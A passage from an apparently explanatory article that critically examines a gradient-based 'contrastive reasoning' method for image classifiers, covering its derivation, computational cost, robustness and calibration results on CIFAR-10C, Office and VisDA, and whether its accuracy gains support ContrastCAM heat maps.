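4. From each gradient, keep only the slopes for that class's own weights. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gives 64 slopes per class, or 640 in all.
5. Scale the slopes to lie between −1 and 1 and join them into one list.
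6. Train the second network to predict the true labels of the training pictures from their lists. The standard version for ResNet-18 has three layers and about 223,000 weights.
7. For a new picture, repeat steps 2 to 5 and use the second network's prediction.

ContrastCAM uses gradients with respect to activations, while step 3 uses gradients with respect to weights, so the two gradients mean different things. None of these steps makes a heat map.

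### What the second network receives

Write *h* for the list of features that enter the last layer, and $W_Q$ for the weights that turn them into the logit of class Q. With the cross-entropy loss and Q as the target, the chain rule gives the slopes that step 4 keeps:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_Q} = (p_Q-1)\,h$$

In the invented bird network, the features are the averages of the three channels, 2, 1 and 1. The second network would receive these nine numbers, before scaling:

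| Class used as the label | Multiplier | Body | Straight neck | Fox-like patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill | −0.128 | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Flamingo | −0.882 | −1.76 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Fox | −0.990 | −1.98 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

Each row of the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the same list of feature activations, multiplied by a different number. In the flamingo row, the body's value is twice the neck's, but the ContrastCAM map for flamingo shows the neck and leaves out the body. ContrastCAM uses gradients with respect to the activations, which contain the class weights, and these weights differ between the two birds for the neck but are the same for the body.

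For their main experiments, Prabhushankar and AlRegib replaced cross-entropy with the squared error between each logit and *M*, the average top logit in the training set. The multiplier then becomes $\frac{2}{N}(y_Q-M)$, but the rows are still copies of *h*.

The second network therefore receives no information that the first network's last layer didn't already have. All *N* rows come from the same features, so noise that distorts the features distorts every row. This undermines the argument that the method resists noise because noise would have to disrupt *N* separate relations between classes instead of one.

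The formula also affects how much computation is needed. Step 3 as written takes *N* backward passes per picture. Prabhushankar and AlRegib reduce this to one by using all the classes as targets at once. Their proof uses an approximation and assumes a well-trained network, but for squared error the shortcut is exact, because the slopes for each class depend only on that class's own target. In their test, accuracy was 71.57% with the shortcut and 71.43% without it. Even the one backward pass is unnecessary, since multiplying the features by $y_Q-M$ after the forward pass gives the same numbers. This can be done for many pictures at once, whereas their code extracts gradients one picture at a time, which they mention as a limitation.

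Memory is a harder problem. VGG-16 has 4,096 features before its last layer, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes each list would contain about 4.1 million numbers. If the second network's first layer had 300 units, that layer alone would need about 1.2 billion weights. Prabhushankar and AlRegib concede that the method is prohibitive for large *N*, and they test its accuracy on at most 31 classes.

### Is this abductive reasoning?

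Abductive reasoning infers the hypothesis that would best explain an observation. Prabhushankar describes ordinary classification as inference from cause to effect and contrastive inference as inference from effect to cause. *Stochastic Surprisal* (2023), which applies contrastive questions to recognition and image quality, equates abduction with "inference to the best explanation".

Part of the procedure fits this description. Step 3 treats each class in turn as the correct one and measures how the weights would have to change for the network to predict it. A class that requires little change is, in a sense, a good hypothesis.

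But "abductive" describes only where the inputs came from, not how the method reaches its final answer, because the method never compares the hypotheses and picks the best. If it chose the class with the lowest cross-entropy loss, it would always choose P, because the most probable class has the lowest loss. The second network can correct errors only because it has learned from labelled pictures which lists of numbers go with which classes. This is inductive learning, as in the first network, and it doesn't involve scoring how well a class explains the picture.

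### Accuracy on distorted pictures

CIFAR-10C applies 19 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures at five strengths, which makes 950,000 pictures. The second network learned only from clean ones. Prabhushankar and AlRegib report these accuracies:

| First network | Alone | With the second network | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.89% | 71.40% | 3.51 |
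| ResNet-50 | 71.80% | 75.20% | 3.40 |
| VGG-16 | 68.96% | 73.79% | 4.83 |
| ResNet-18, trained with some distorted pictures | 76.86% | 77.98% | 1.12 |
| WideResNet, trained with AugMix | 89.85% | 89.89% | 0.04 |

The gain exceeded 5 points for 7 of the 19 distortions with ResNet-18, and it grew with the strength of the distortion. It was small for changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, perhaps because the last layer's features have lost that kind of detail.

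AugMix trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered pictures. The AugMix network has a different architecture from ResNet-18, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Judging by the table, though, the second network seems to help most when the first isn't robust. For someone who can retrain the first network, that's probably worth trying before adding a second one.

The second network did not improve accuracy on clean pictures, where ResNet-18 scored 91.02% alone and 90.93% with it. Prabhushankar and AlRegib claim this is because the gradients for the other classes shrink towards zero on familiar pictures. The formula implies the opposite, since a confident network has a multiplier near zero for P and large ones for the other classes. A simpler explanation is that both networks learned from the same clean pictures, which the original last layer already fits well.

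In their 2022 overview, AlRegib and Prabhushankar give a gain of 4% on CIFAR-10C and 5.2% on Office, and credit both to the 2021 work on contrastive reasoning. That work's own average for CIFAR-10C was 3.47 points, so 4% is generous. (It also gained 2.56 points on a noisy version of STL-10, another photograph dataset.)

*Introspective Learning* reports the Office results. Office contains pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a DSLR camera. The networks were trained on pictures from one source and tested on pictures from another. The average gain across the 20 published comparisons is 5.4 points, close to the overview's 5.2, but individual results range from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 13.6.

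The results behind the average vary even more on VisDA, where a ResNet-18 trained on computer-generated pictures had to classify real ones. Overall accuracy rose from 38.1% to 43.6%, but it fell for 5 of the 12 classes. Accuracy on cars rose from 54.8% to 79.9%, while accuracy on motorcycles fell from 72.7% to 46.6% and accuracy on buses from 38.1% to 19.6%. The second network may just guess "car" more often, and a table of which classes it confuses would show whether it does.

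### Calibration and other tasks

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its prediction a probability of 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10C, the second network reduced it for all four ResNets:

| Network | ECE alone | ECE with the second network |
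|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Prabhushankar and AlRegib summarise this as a reduction of about 42%, though their rounded figures give a reduction closer to 48%. For the AugMix network, calibration error fell by 43% even though accuracy hardly changed. Better calibration may therefore be a stronger reason to use the method than better accuracy. However, the comparison leaves out temperature scaling, a standard remedy that divides all the logits by one fitted number. Temperature scaling takes far less computation than training a second network and never changes the predicted class.

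Results on other tasks are mixed. One task is detecting pictures from outside the dataset the network learned from. With a simple detector based on the top probability, the second network cut the false-positive rate for texture photographs from 58.7% to 19.7%, but with a stronger detector called ODIN, it raised the rate for one set of scenes from 6.6% to 23.7%. In active learning, where the network selects which pictures people label next, the second network raised accuracy on noisy pictures by about 0.6 to 1.5 points.

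### Where the gain comes from

The second network is bigger than the layer it replaces, but size alone doesn't explain the gain. Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested this with ResNet-18 by training larger classifiers on the ordinary 64 features. Two three-layer versions scored 63.6% and 64.8% on CIFAR-10C, worse than the original network's 67.9%. A single layer trained on the 640 gradient numbers scored 71%, while a classifier of about the same size trained on the ordinary features scored 66.9%.

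Another control showed a smaller benefit from the gradients. A ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, which learns features without labels by comparing altered copies of pictures, scored 70.28%, and the second network raised that to 73.32%. But a small classifier trained with labels on SimCLR's ordinary features already reached 72.79%, so the gradients accounted for only 0.53 points of the 3.04-point gain. They added between 0.5 and 0.9 points for the other three ResNets.

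The choice of loss casts further doubt on the role of contrast. Prabhushankar and AlRegib tried nine losses, and all of them beat the original network. Cross-entropy, which ContrastCAM uses, did worst, at 69.47%. One of the others was the absolute difference between each logit and *M*. The slope of an absolute difference depends only on its sign:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_Q} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}(y_Q-M)\,h$$

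Since *M* is the average *top* logit, the logits of the losing classes should nearly always be below it. Their rows are then identical copies of −*h*, which don't distinguish one foil from another. Only the row for P can have a different sign. Yet this version scored 70.72%, achieving about 80% of the full gain.

If the code follows the published description, most of the improvement doesn't depend on detailed contrasts between classes. The scaling in step 5 might explain some of it. A distortion that weakens all the features by the same factor would make no difference to the scaled list in this version, but it would change the logits that the original last layer computes. Two further controls would help:

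- Scale the ordinary 64 features in the same way and train the second network on those. If it does as well, the gradients aren't needed.
- Replace the last layer's weights with random ones before computing the gradients. The multipliers then have nothing to do with the classes, so any remaining gain can't come from contrasts between them.

### Does a better prediction support the heat map?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar argue that gradients from an explanation method receive "indirect validation" of their power to explain when they also help with tasks such as recognising noisy pictures. The argument has some merit, because gradients that contained no information about the picture couldn't help to classify it.

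But a contrastive heat map is meant to show something much more specific, that the network chose spoonbill over flamingo because of something in a particular place. The second network's success can't be evidence for the location. In a ResNet, each feature in *h* is the average of one final activation map. Shuffling the cells of those maps would scatter the heat over the picture, but it wouldn't change the averages, so the second network's prediction would stay the same.

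The success also doesn't show what made the first network predict P. Suppose the first network classifies a blurred spoonbill as a flamingo and the second network corrects it. The features must have contained enough information to identify a spoonbill, but the first network evidently didn't use it well enough. A faithful explanation has to identify what led to "flamingo", and the information that made the correction possible may have played little part in that.

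The published maps and gains mostly come from different networks as well. Prabhushankar and AlRegib illustrated reflection with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, whose map highlights a spoonbill's body when the foil is a crane. They measured the gains on CIFAR-10C, Office and VisDA, which have far fewer classes. Their image-quality experiment has no foil, because its loss compares a picture with its reconstruction. The gradients still raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.872 to 0.908 on one dataset and from 0.869 to 0.877 on another, so gradients can be useful even without a "rather than" question.

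Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that the network bases its predictions on relevant features. Prabhushankar and AlRegib warn that the second network strengthens any bias in the first, much like confirmation bias in people. If the first network recognises spoonbills by the water around them, the second can learn to rely on the water too, and may do well on blurred pictures because water is still recognisable when blurred.

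To test directly whether the gains are connected to the maps, one could take each picture that the second network corrects from Q to P, make the map for "Why P, rather than Q?", and check whether masking the highlighted region undoes the correction more often than masking a random region of the same size. Ideally, other researchers would run this test and the two missing controls, because the group that developed ContrastCAM reported all the gains above. CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 are small enough that these experiments would take little compute.
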